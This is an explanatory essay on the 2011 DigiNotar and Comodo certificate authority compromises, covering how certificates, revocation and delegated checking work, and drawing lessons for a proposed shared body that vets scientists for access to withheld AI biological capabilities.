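# Certificate authority compromises as a precedent for a shared body that vets scientists for AI access

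## How certificates and researcher credentials work

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for websites. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, it cannot tell on its own who runs the machine at the other end. It relies on a certificate, a signed digital statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website or person. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the authorities whose certificates they accept, and much of what people do on the web depends on those organisations. Some of these authorities have failed. In 2011 an attacker obtained false certificates through a reseller of the authority Comodo, and a few months later an intruder took control of the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Symantec had no break-in, but browser makers withdrew trust from it in 2017 and 2018 after years of poor oversight.

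AI companies now face a similar problem with strangers who say they are biologists. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the knowledge behind a bioweapon is also the knowledge behind a vaccine or an antidote. A company that withholds hazardous biological capabilities from everybody therefore withholds them from vaccine researchers too. One proposed solution is a shared body that would vet scientists and issue researcher credentials, which several AI companies would accept. Each credential would be a signed statement that the body has checked this person and that they may use AI capabilities the public cannot. Like a certificate authority, the body would be an issuer, meaning that others accept its signed statements as proof. Certificate authorities have a well-documented history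 of failures, and how much of it applies to vetting scientists depends on how the two systems work.

### One certificate, step by step

Certificates use pairs of keys. The holder of a pair keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Only the private key can produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can verify. Websites and certificate authorities each have their own pair, and an authority signs certificates with its private key, called its signing key. Anyone who can use the signing key can make certificates that pass verification, even if the authority didn't mean to issue them.

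Suppose a bookshop wants encrypted connections to its website. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes one authority's fully automated procedure. Software on the bookshop's server contacts the authority and identifies itself with a new account key. The authority replies with a challenge that only someone in control of the domain name should be able to meet. The owner might have to put a file at a particular place on the site. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes another option, in which the authority provides a token and the owner's software publishes a value derived from it in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. If the authority looks up the value and finds a match, it treats that account as entitled to act for the domain.

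The server then sends a request containing the website's public key, signed with both the matching private key and the account key. The authority verifies both signatures, signs a certificate that ties the public key to the domain name, and returns it. It also submits the certificate to public logs, where outsiders can see what it has issued. This process establishes that the applicant controls the domain name, but not that the applicant is honest or actually sells books.

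The domain check cannot run over HTTPS, so an attacker who diverts the certificate authority's queries might pass a check on somebody else's domain. Let's Encrypt repeats the check from several points on the network, which makes the diversion much harder. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required certificate authorities to do something similar since March 2025. The Forum is a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser suppliers, and its rules have force only because browser makers adopt and enforce them.

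An issuer can also delegate checks to a registration authority (RA), which reviews applicants and can sometimes trigger issuance but does not sign certificates itself. The organisation requesting certificates often acts as the RA for its own people and machines because it has the local knowledge, according to *Preparing for and Responding to Certification Authority Compromise and Fraudulent Certificate Issuance* (Turner, Polk and Barker, 2012), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That is a sensible reason to delegate, and it applies at least as well to universities and their scientists, but the issuer then signs certificates based on checks it did not see. Since August 2017 the Forum has barred authorities from delegating the domain check to outside parties, though they may still delegate other checks, such as those on an organisation's identity.

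Finally, when a customer visits, the bookshop's server presents its certificate to the browser, which is the relying party, meaning the party that acts on the credential. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the customer asked for, checks the expiry date, and verifies the signature. Usually the signature leads to an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed, and so on up to a root certificate that the browser already holds. The root certificates it holds make up its root store. If the chain ends at one of these roots, and the server shows that it has the private key matching the certificate, the browser connects and displays the padlock.

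### What a false certificate is worth

A false credential is one that passes verification even though its content is untrue or nobody properly approved it. A false certificate for a mail service does little damage by itself, because people who type the service's domain name still reach the real servers. The attacker also has to redirect them, which he can do by controlling the network they use or by corrupting the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches domain names to server addresses. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report on DigiNotar, judged that the attacker there had most likely corrupted DNS. In this kind of attack, someone floods a DNS server with forged replies until it stores a wrong address, which it then gives to everyone who looks up the name.

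Redirecting traffic is not enough for the attacker either. He can copy the mail service's genuine certificate, which is public, but he lacks the matching private key, so the browser refuses to connect or shows a warning. A false certificate gets around this because it contains a public key that the attacker generated, and his machine holds the matching private key. The name matches, the date is valid, and the signature leads to the root store, so the browser shows the padlock. The connection is encrypted, but it ends at the attacker's machine.

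From there he can pass the traffic on to the real service and read it on the way (a man-in-the-middle attack), or he can show an imitation login page and collect passwords. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) traced the consequences of one intercepted mail session. Besides the messages, the attacker may capture the login cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in, and use it later to open the mailbox and read stored mail. Once he receives the victim's mail, he can ask other services to reset the victim's passwords. A false certificate for one website can therefore let an attacker take over a person's accounts at companies that have never dealt with the authority that issued it.

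### Cancelling a certificate

Revocation means cancelling an individual credential before it expires. Certificate authorities have had two ways to announce it. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a regularly updated, time-stamped list of cancelled certificates, which the authority signs and browsers can fetch. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server that the authority runs, and the server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

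A certificate authority can revoke only the certificates it knows about. According to Prins, the protocol for checking a certificate's status (OCSP) normally returned "good" in 2011 for a serial number absent from the authority's records. It would therefore have confirmed as valid any certificate that an intruder issued without leaving a record.

Lists of revoked certificates go out of date between updates. Their replacement, OCSP, was attractive because it let browsers check a certificate's status live. But these checks reveal to the certificate authority which site a person at a particular network address is visiting. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives that privacy risk as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The servers were also notoriously overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. The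 Forum made OCSP optional and the older lists compulsory from March 2024.

Both methods have a more serious problem when the browser gets no answer. If the browser refuses to connect, a fault at one authority's server makes the websites of all its customers unreachable. That policy would have been hard to defend with servers as unreliable as the ones heise online describes. If the browser connects anyway, revocation gives little protection against an attacker with a false certificate. Such a certificate is useful only to someone who can interfere with the victim's traffic, and that person can usually also block the status query or the download of a new list. Internet Explorer 6, still in use in 2011, did not support OCSP at all.

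Expiry is a cruder protection, but it works without anyone having to send a message. The Forum's rules have capped a website certificate's life at 200 days since March 2026, and the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Even under the 47-day cap, an attacker could read someone's mail for weeks before the certificate expires.

### Four kinds of failure

How a certificate authority was compromised determines how much else has to be revoked, though people often say only that it "was hacked." Turner and colleagues divide attacks into impersonation of an applicant, compromise of a registration authority, compromise of the issuer's own system, and theft of its key. For comparing issuers, it makes sense to group the first two, because in both the bad approval comes from the stage where applicants are checked. It also makes sense to add careless issuance, which their scheme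 omits because it involves no attacker.

An attacker who steals a copy of a signing key can sign certificates on his own computer whenever he likes, and the issuer will have no record of them. Removing him from the issuer's network does not stop him, because he still has the key. He can also sign revocation lists, including ones that omit his false certificates.

Issuers guard against theft by keeping the key inside a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without releasing the key. This prevents copying but not unauthorised use. An intruder who controls the server that sends requests to the device can make it sign whatever he wants while the key is active, as happened at DigiNotar. Unlike someone who has stolen the key, he can no longer sign once he loses access. But while he is inside he may be able to alter the logs, in which case the issuer cannot tell which certificates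 it signed.

A deceived or hijacked registration authority is a narrower problem. An attacker persuades it that he owns a domain, or steals its login and approves his own requests, as in the Comodo case. The issuer's signing system then works as designed, but on a request that should never have reached it. The issuer's records normally still show what it signed, so it can find the false certificates and cancel them.

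Careless issuance happens without an attacker, when staff or partners skip the required checks or issue certificates against the rules. Symantec is the standard example. The broader term, mis-issuance, covers any certificate issued in breach of the rules, whether or not an attacker was involved. Carelessly issued certificates may never harm anyone, but they weaken the reason to trust the issuer's other certificates, and it is much less clear what a relying party should do about that.

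The response that Turner and colleagues prescribe depends on whether the issuer can still tell its good certificates from the bad ones. After impersonation or a compromised registration authority, the issuer revokes the false certificates and warns the organisations named in them and anyone who might rely on them. Other customers need do nothing. After a system compromise or key theft, every customer needs a new certificate from a different issuer, and if the affected authority is a root, every relying party must also remove the root certificate from its systems. In practice these kinds of compromise overlap, because an issuer that supervises its partners carelessly makes them easier to hijack.

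### The matching roles in researcher vetting

In researcher vetting, the applicant is a scientist. A vouching institution (a university, company or institute) confirms who she is and what she works on, the vetting body issues the credential, and an AI company relies on it when unlocking the capability. Two papers propose parts of this system. Under the design in *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), researchers would apply through their home institution, and each company that hosts a biological AI tool would keep a list of institutions whose endorsements it accepts, which is close to a root store. The design has no central issuer, although hosts would share a list of people and institutions they have excluded. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves the checking to a tool's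 developer or to a platform that hosts several tools. The checks would become stricter as the risk grows. An institutional email address may be enough for a low-risk tool, while a more hazardous one would call for firmer proof of identity and of a place in the scientific community, and the most hazardous would call for evidence of a specific project, such as a grant document.

| Role | On the web | In researcher vetting |
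|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Website owner | Scientist |
| Checker | Registration authority, or the issuer itself | Vouching institution |
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Shared vetting body |
| Relying party | Browser | AI company |
| List of accepted issuers | Root store | Each AI company's list of vetting bodies it accepts |
| What the credential attests | This key belongs to this website | The issuer has checked this scientist, who may use withheld capabilities |

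The shared vetting body in the table is a proposal, and none appears to be operating as of October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have their own trusted access programme, The Irish Times reported in September. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, is open to selected institutions whose governance and safety controls OpenAI has considered, so the company is both issuer and relying party. The three companies are also working on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, but that plan grew out of a call to test powerful models before release, which is a different task from vetting scientists.

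## Full takeover of an issuer: DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between Dutch notaries. By 2011 it issued certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, the Dutch government's online services and ordinary websites. The website business brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of 2011, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement by DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO. Browsers nevertheless accepted a DigiNotar certificate for any website, including Google's.

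### From the web servers to the signing servers

DigiNotar protected its certificate servers well against physical intrusion. It kept them in an inner room with the hardware security module that held the signing keys, and staff needed a door card, a hand scan and a PIN to enter. Two people had to approve each application before an employee in a separate room processed it. The software then signed the certificate automatically if someone had activated the right key with a smartcard.

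Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder, who may have been one person or several, broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. Both ran outdated software with known vulnerabilities. DigiNotar had divided its internal network into 24 segments, but its firewall allowed many exceptions, and over the next two weeks the intruder moved through the office network. On 1 July he reached the segment that contained the certificate servers. These all belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's login gave access to all of them, and Prins judged the password weak. The intruder could now operate the servers without entering the locked room that held them.

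It still took him nine days to get a certificate. His first attempts, on 2 July, failed. Between 7 and 9 July he seems to have experimented outside office hours by reissuing old customer requests. On Sunday 10 July, shortly after one in the afternoon, he obtained a false certificate that covered every address under google.com. By midnight he had 283 false certificates from two servers. On one of those servers he had already installed tools that sent files out automatically.

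### The first alarm

DigiNotar had a daily automated test for this kind of abuse, which compared the certificates its servers had issued with the office records of approved applications. An intruder who controls the signing servers can issue certificates without an application, but those certificates won't match any record. But the test had stopped working, and staff got it running again only on 19 July. It promptly found certificates that matched no application. If it had been running on 11 July, it might have exposed the first batch within a day.

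DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, according to Prins. The next morning, staff started the console of one certificate server and saw it issuing more. They shut the machine down, but it had already produced another 124. DigiNotar later described the 124 as an isolated repeat of an earlier batch and said it had already taken steps to stop the certificates from getting out. On 20 July, staff also found a script containing a message from the intruder, with a phrase that had appeared in the attack on Comodo's reseller that March.

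DigiNotar revoked 129 more certificates on 21 July. On 25 July it called in the outside security firm that did its regular penetration tests and audits. The firm reported on 27 July that the intruder had gained administrative rights on the outer web servers and two certificate servers. DigiNotar revoked another 75 certificates that day, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the incident.

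DigiNotar seems to have removed the intruder. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no connection from inside the network to his known addresses after 22 July, and no trace of him after 24 July. But he had already taken the fraudulent certificates, which stayed valid unless DigiNotar revoked them.

DigiNotar apparently revoked only the false certificates it could find in its databases, assuming that the databases were complete. It revoked 332 in the three July batches, exactly the number Fox-IT later recovered from those databases. Fox-IT's full count, based mainly on log entries, was 531. The 199 that DigiNotar missed included a certificate for all Google addresses, valid until July 2013.

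DigiNotar had at least one sign in July that the danger had not passed. On 28 July it discovered that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of a false certificate. Whoever did this presumably had the certificate, or at least knew its serial number. That certificate might already have been revoked, but the check was good evidence that the intruder meant to use what he had taken.

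### Interception in Iran

Mass use of the certificate that DigiNotar had missed began on 4 August. People in Iran who tried to reach Google arrived at an impostor's machine, which presented that certificate. Many of their browsers then checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid. The server had no record of the serial number, so it returned "good". It did this 654,313 times before DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August.

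Investigators also used those queries to estimate the scale of the attack. The server logged the time, serial number and internet address for each one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted queries about the Google certificate from 298,140 different addresses, which they called a very rough approximation of the number of users affected. The count may be too low, because a household, an office or an internet café can share one address, and because it omits people whose browsers did not make status checks. It also includes some people several times because their providers assign them a new address each day, which could make it too high. The log doesn't show how many victims typed in a password, or whether anyone later used it.

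Fox-IT's two reports give different figures for the share of victims in Iran. The interim report of September 2011 lists about 300,000 IP addresses, over 99% of them Iranian. The final report's summary puts the Iranian share of addresses at 95%, but its detailed chapter gives 95% as the share of requests (634,665 out of 665,974). The same chapter mentions roughly 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would make the Iranian share of addresses about 98%. The discrepancy matters little, because many of the people behind the foreign addresses were probably Iranians too. When the investigators sampled those addresses, they found mostly proxies, virtual private networks and exit points of Tor, an anonymity network, which Iranians could have been using to get around surveillance or censorship.

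Those foreign addresses are one reason Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely corrupted DNS. Intercepting traffic on Iranian lines would not normally have caught connections that ran through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad. Corrupted DNS could, because a computer may still look up names locally even when the rest of its traffic goes through the tunnel. The queries also came in peaks with sudden drops, as one would expect if forged DNS entries kept expiring and the attacker had to plant them again. A permanent change to a server high up in DNS would have produced steadier traffic. Fox-IT said it could not be certain, though, without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

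Several traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran. The intruder usually connected through other machines, but once connected directly for a few seconds from an Iranian broadband subscriber's address. The same address had been used to check the status of a false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after it was created. The traces don't show who ordered the operation, but they do link the break-in to the interception, because the first three status checks on the Google certificate came from another Iranian address that had connected to DigiNotar's hacked web server.

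### A warning from Chrome

The attack became public because Chrome, Google's browser, ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. This technique, called certificate pinning, specifies in advance which certificates or issuers a browser should expect for a particular site. A certificate signed by DigiNotar passed the ordinary check, but Chrome detected that it was the wrong one for Google.

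On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the resulting warning on a Google support forum, and others soon reported the same warning. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August.

Staff searched the certificate software for the serial number and found no record of it. Without a record they could not revoke the certificate, so they created a second one with the same serial number and revoked that. This worked because status checks use only the serial number. It also showed that the software could issue two different certificates under one number.

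The discovery depended heavily on the attacker's choice of target. He had 19 false certificates for Yahoo's login page, 22 for Skype and 14 for Facebook, and Chrome's extra check on Google sites would not have covered any of them. A smaller attack might well have gone unnoticed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found eight other unknown serial numbers that the status server had confirmed as good, each queried between one and 231 times. These queries may have come from tests by the attacker or from interceptions of a few selected people. Fox-IT could not match any of the eight to a certificate, so nobody knows which websites they were for.

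### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar learned of the break-in on 19 July, but the public did not hear of it until 29 August, and then from other people. On 30 August its parent company, VASCO, said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and procedures, that an outside audit in July had concluded that all the false certificates were revoked, and that the attack had left DigiNotar's government business "completely unaffected". Three days later, Fox-IT's preliminary findings showed that the intruder had also breached the server for government certificates. DigiNotar reported the crime to the police on 5 September.

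The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that no statute at the time required companies to report a security breach. But Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the government's own audit service, notes that issuers of government certificates had a contractual duty to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the scheme. The review concludes that DigiNotar concealed the break-in, and that the problem came to light far too late as a result. If DigiNotar sincerely believed that the attack had not affected its government certificates, it may have thought the duty did not apply. However, that belief rested on a two-day investigation, and DigiNotar, which would suffer from disclosure, was also the one deciding whether it was necessary.

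DigiNotar may have stayed silent for longer. Computable (2011), a Dutch trade publication, reported that the cabinet blamed DigiNotar for saying nothing after it first detected an attempted break-in on 19 June. But VASCO and Fox-IT both date the detection to 19 July, and Fox-IT's reconstruction draws on DigiNotar's incident reports and interviews with the people involved, so the June date may be a mistake.

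An early warning could have made a difference, because mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates. By then it knew that some of them carried Google's name, and if warned, Google could have looked out for others. Browser makers could have asked whether the list of revoked certificates was complete. They might also have blocked the authorities involved, though this would have disrupted DigiNotar's genuine customers. Instead of warning them, DigiNotar relied on revoking the certificates it had found.

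### Why nobody could measure the damage

Fox-IT started work on 30 August and had to find out which certificates were false. An issuer would normally check its logs, but DigiNotar's signing software kept its logs on servers where the intruder had full administrative rights. Someone had also deleted database records. Logging on the server for government and legal-signature certificates stopped for eight hours on 2 July, and on the public website server it stopped for six and a half hours after the first large batch of false certificates. Two log files failed the signing software's integrity check.

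Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore treated a suspicious log entry as a sign that something had happened, but did not take a clean log as proof that nothing had. They noted that the intruder could have backed up the databases and logs, issued any certificates he wanted, and then restored the backup, erasing all trace of them.

The hardware security module's log might have settled some of the doubt, because a record of when each key was switched off would have shown when the intruder could not have used it. But the module kept the log only briefly and erased it whenever it lost power. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate machine, and DigiNotar had not done so. DigiNotar also could not produce records of when staff had used the smartcards that activated the keys.

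The limited evidence suggested that many keys had been active all the time. To protect users, DigiNotar's servers automatically signed new lists of revoked certificates. The keys had to stay active for this, which gave the intruder access to working keys. DigiNotar could identify only one exception, the key of its authority for card payments in shops. It said the smartcard for that key had stayed in a vault throughout.

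Each of the eight servers hosted several authorities, in the sense of separate signing identities with their own keys. The evidence differed a good deal from one server to the next:

| What the server was for | Known false certificates | Serial numbers with no matching certificate | Authorities signing revocation lists automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public websites | 446 | 203 | 10 |
| Large private clients | 85 | 0 | 8 |
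| DigiNotar's root certificates | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Government and legal signatures | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Taxi driver registration | 0 | 24 | none found |
| Dutch Bar Association | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Card payments in shops | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Testing | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Fox-IT found the unmatched serial numbers by comparing a database of serial numbers with a database of certificates. Including recovered deleted files, it found 236 serial numbers that belonged to no known certificate. Software errors or abandoned requests could explain some of them. But the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran appeared only in one of the deleted files, so at least some of the others probably belonged to false certificates too. Fox-IT could not use the logs to identify which ones, because they recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number. For the public website server, it could not match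 198 log entries without a certificate to 203 serial numbers without one.

Another reason the count of 531 was a minimum is that Fox-IT recognised false certificates by their conspicuous names, such as those of the CIA, Israel's Mossad, and rival certificate authorities. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch company would have looked legitimate. Prins wrote in the interim report that there was no indication of further false certificates, but acknowledged that others might exist. The final report, eleven months later, called the total unverifiable.

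Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even one that DigiNotar had properly issued. It thought that the software could probably produce a certificate with the same name, serial number and dates as an existing one, differing only in the public key and the identifier derived from it. An intruder could therefore have made such a copy of a certificate issued years earlier. Checking the original application would not expose the copy, since it would match the same paperwork, and accepting only certificates dated before 17 June would not exclude it.

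A more complete investigation could have found more false certificates, but it is hard to see how it could have shown that there were no others. The hardware security module's log was gone, and the intruder had been able to rewrite the other logs. The investigators copied the disks of 265 systems, but they had a time limit and, in line with the ministry's wishes, left out the backup tapes, about 40 workstations and nearly all the equipment at DigiNotar's second site. That site held standby certificate servers and another hardware security module. Some of the tapes might have preserved older records, but not records of anything the intruder issued and erased between two backups.

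The trustee in DigiNotar's bankruptcy made a similar objection in court after the Dutch telecoms regulator cancelled the company's registration as an issuer of legal-signature certificates. The trustee argued that the regulator should have investigated further before acting on an interim report full of reservations. The Rotterdam district court (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013) disagreed. It found that the intruder had seriously compromised the network and that nobody could establish afterwards exactly what he had done, so DigiNotar could no longer guarantee that its certificates were reliable. It did not matter whether anyone had actually misused a legal-signature certificate. This seems right for a credential meant to save other people from checking for themselves, because they would have to start checking again if the issuer could not tell which of its credentials were reliable.

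### Records an intruder cannot rewrite

DigiNotar had passed its audits, and the most recent report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Dirkx observes that government supervisors relied heavily on the auditor but paid little attention to how thoroughly it examined the technology. The company knew about every audit in advance, and some dealt mainly with management procedures. An audit of procedures can confirm that a firm has a rule for approving applications, but it is less likely to catch an unpatched web server or a daily test that has stopped running.

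Hoogstraaten and colleagues drew lessons mostly about detecting an intruder and reconstructing what he did. They recommended moving logs off the systems whose activity they record. Where logging is vital, the log server can sit behind a one-way connection, so that the certificate server can send it entries but nobody who controls the certificate server can change them afterwards. This would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar, but it would have given investigators a record they could trust, at least up to the moment he switched logging off, and the sudden lack of new entries would have been a reason to investigate.

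They also advised issuers to check for status queries about serial numbers that match no known certificate. DigiNotar had the data to do this, since its status server received the first such query on the evening of 10 July, within hours of the first false certificate. From 4 August it received hundreds of thousands about a single number. The volume alone might not have attracted attention, because the server handled about 300,000 queries on an average day, but comparing the queries with the list of issued certificates would have flagged that number at once.

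This check complements the daily test that raised the alarm on 19 July. That test looked for certificates without an application, and it could find only those still in DigiNotar's database. Status queries can expose a certificate even after an intruder has deleted every record of it, but only once somebody uses it and the victim's browser checks its status. Both methods need a trustworthy list of what the issuer meant to approve. DigiNotar kept such records in its office network, which the intruder had also entered.

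On 1 September DigiNotar took Fox-IT's advice and reversed its status server's default, so that the server returned "revoked" for any serial number not in the office records. For browsers that checked with the server, this cancelled the remaining unknown certificates without anyone having to find them. But a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one would still have passed.

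## An attack through a reseller: Comodo, 2011

The DigiNotar intruder needed more than three weeks to get from a public web server to a false certificate for Google. In March of the same year, somebody used a stolen username and password to get Google certificates from another authority, Comodo. This was possible because Comodo used delegated checking, in which a partner, called a registration authority (RA), decides who gets a certificate, but the issuer keeps the signing key. When the RA places an order, the issuer's system signs the certificate.

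Certificate orders sometimes faced very few checks before they were signed. Paul van Brouwershaven, of the Dutch hosting provider Networking4all, posted Comodo's guidelines for web hosts on a Mozilla mailing list, in a discussion that Schultze (2011) opened as *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*. The host had to satisfy itself that the customer existed and had the right to the domain name, then tick a box reading "I have sufficiently validated this application". Web hosts are well placed to make these checks, since they often run the customer's website and already bill its owner. But the partner whose login the attacker stole could order certificates for any domain, including those of companies the partner had never dealt with.

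### Nine certificates in one evening

Hallam-Baker (2011) wrote in *The Recent RA Compromise*, a post on Comodo's blog, that the login belonged to a reseller in southern Europe. A man who later claimed responsibility said he had broken into the reseller's server and found the login inside a program file. Comodo told Gervase Markham of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that it believed the man's account was broadly accurate. Comodo also said that the reseller had written the file itself and that Comodo had not known it existed, as Markham (2011) reported in *Responses from Comodo*.

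On 15 March 2011 the attacker used the stolen login to create his own user ID. He obtained nine certificates in about two hours. Comodo (2011) thought he had come with a list of targets, because he produced the certificate requests so quickly. Three of the certificates were for Yahoo's login page. The others were for two Google addresses, the login pages of Skype and Microsoft's Live service, Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, and "global trustee", which Comodo counted as one of seven domains although it is not a domain name.

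Comodo stressed that nobody had compromised its infrastructure or its signing keys. That seems to be true, but it made no difference to browsers, because a browser that verifies Comodo's signature on a certificate cannot determine who approved the request or whether they checked anything. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in Auckland, gave an extreme example in Schultze's thread. An authority could connect its signing device to a public website that signs whatever anyone submits and still truthfully claim that nobody had compromised its key.

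Comodo had also signed the nine certificates directly with a root key, without an intermediate certificate. If each partner had had its own intermediate, browser makers could have blocked everything issued through this partner in one step. In *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), a post on its security blog, Mozilla complained that direct signing had ruled out some countermeasures. Mozilla also asked Comodo to give every partner a separate intermediate. Andy Steingruebl, writing from a PayPal address, warned that if the partners ran the intermediates themselves, Comodo would no longer see their orders, which was how it had caught the attacker. Schultze preferred that Comodo do all the checking and signing but use a different intermediate for each partner. Kathleen Wilson, who managed Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, agreed that Comodo should keep control of the intermediates.

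### What limited the harm

An internal check at Comodo detected the attack within hours, while the attacker was still using the account. Comodo suspended the account and revoked the certificates, which it said it did "immediately on discovery." Its revocation list, which Mozilla's developers examined in the bug report *Deal with bogus certs issued by Comodo partner*, shows that it revoked three certificates just after 19:00 GMT and the other six around 20:15.

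Only one of the nine certificates was found in use, a Yahoo certificate on a server in Iran. Comodo received the first status check on any of the nine at 21:39, more than an hour after the last revocation, so it replied "revoked". The server in Iran soon stopped responding. Comodo did not know whether the attacker had collected the other eight certificates.

The lack of status checks is weak evidence, since the attacker could have blocked them. As a better test, dveditz suggested checking whether Comodo's normal traffic from Iran had dropped, because blocking would also stop queries about genuine certificates. Mozilla later reported that neither it nor Comodo had found any sign of blocking.

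Comodo at first told Mozilla about only seven of the nine false certificates. Markham noticed two more revocations in the middle of the same sequence and asked Robin Alden, Comodo's chief technology officer, about them. Alden said they were a coincidence. In fact the attacker had got the Yahoo certificate reissued twice, and Comodo had revoked the two extra certificates without telling Mozilla. Alden apologised, and Mozilla had to block them too in a version of Firefox 4 that it was about to release. Markham could catch the mistake because Comodo's records were intact and its revocation list was public.

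### A second attempt

On 26 March Comodo detected an intrusion into another reseller's account, and it believed the same attacker was responsible. He got no certificates, which Comodo credited to controls it had introduced after 15 March. Under those controls, a partner could no longer approve an order alone.

Accounts of how many partners he compromised differ. On 29 March Alden wrote that "two further RA accounts" had been compromised since the original attack. Two days later Comodo reduced this to one, saying the other case was a reseller's login error. *Comodo Inspires No Confidence as Hacker Compromises Two More Accounts* (Rashid, 2011) reported that the self-described hacker claimed to have "owned 3" of Comodo's partners. Comodo did not confirm that figure; it called his claims broadly accurate, but in answer to a question about earlier messages. Comodo's later statement is probably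 the best guide to what happened to its accounts. But the hacker may also have broken into partners' own computers without using their Comodo logins, and Comodo might not have seen that.

Markham understood the hacker to mean that he had to compromise three partners before he found one he could use. If so, Comodo's central checks had already stopped him twice. But in the message Rashid quotes, the hacker gave a different reason for his choice, saying that the Italian partner had more code and more domains and seemed more closely tied to Comodo.

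Comodo also began restricting partners' logins to known network addresses and issuing hardware tokens for signing in. A contributor to another Mozilla list thread, *Comodo Says Two More RAs Compromised* (2011), called such tokens "snake oil" against this kind of attack. An intruder who controls the partner's computers can use the token while it is plugged in. A token stops someone who has stolen only a password, but an independent check by the issuer works in both cases.

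### Eight days before the public knew

Comodo told Mozilla about the attack on the evening of 16 March, roughly a day after revoking the certificates. Mozilla announced it on 22 March, and Comodo published its own account the next day. By then an outsider, Jacob Appelbaum of the Tor Project, which develops anonymity software, had worked out much of what had happened from public code.

Appelbaum describes how he traced the blocked certificates to Comodo in the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011). On 16 March he noticed a change to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that made the browser reject certificates with particular serial numbers. Firefox soon made a similar change, with a partly overlapping list. Neither list identified the websites the certificates were for, but an authority that wanted them blocked had probably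 revoked them too. Appelbaum therefore downloaded revocation lists from authorities across the web and searched them for the serial numbers. Some of Firefox's numbers matched only after he removed two leading zeros, which came from the way Firefox stored them. The matches were in a list signed under one of Comodo's roots, which gave 15 March as the revocation date.

He contacted Google and Mozilla and agreed to keep quiet until 22 March, when Firefox 4 was due. Mozilla then passed on a request to wait one more day, ostensibly so that Microsoft could finish its fix for Internet Explorer.

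Mozilla gave two reasons for its silence. It feared that the attackers would block Firefox's security updates if they learned that browser makers knew about the certificates. It also had little useful advice for users. They could make Firefox refuse any site whose certificate status it could not confirm, or make it stop trusting Comodo, but either step would have broken a significant part of the legitimate web.

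Robert Ransom argued in a comment on Mozilla's *Firefox Blocking Fraudulent Certificates* (2011) that the attackers could already exploit the certificates, so secrecy only left their victims exposed for longer. Appelbaum added that the warning had gone only to selected companies. Nobody had told the Tor Project, which distributed its own browser.

The critics had the better argument. Mozilla itself thought the attacker knew about the revocations, and anyone watching the browsers' public code could see a fix was coming. Fear of blocked updates might justify waiting a day or two, but people at risk of surveillance could have decided for themselves whether to put up with a partly broken web for a week. On 25 March Mozilla conceded that its silence had been "the wrong decision". Even so, browser makers could start work on a fix within about a day of the attack because Comodo told them, whereas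 DigiNotar told them nothing for six weeks.

The fix showed how little the browser makers relied on revocation. Comodo had already revoked all the certificates, but as far as Gutmann (2011) could tell in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, every browser maker had hard-coded its software to reject them.

### A state attacker or a careless arrangement

Comodo concluded that this was "likely to be a state-driven attack". The attacker's IP addresses were mainly Iranian, and he targeted communication services rather than banks. Comodo also thought he could use the certificates only if he controlled DNS. Hallam-Baker noted that the targets would suit a government spying on dissidents, but acknowledged that the Iranian addresses might have been used to mislead investigators.

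Gutmann was not convinced. He argued that a hobbyist who had found a way into an authority would also order a few certificates for famous sites and put one on a test server to see whether browsers complained. In late March a man calling himself an individual hacker claimed responsibility and published the private key for the false Mozilla certificate. Since whoever requests a certificate generates the key, Markham concluded that the man had either carried out the attack or belonged to the group that did. The key doesn't show whether a government was behind him. He also didn't need control of DNS, because an attacker can intercept traffic by interfering with how networks route it, as Schultze pointed out in Markham's thread.

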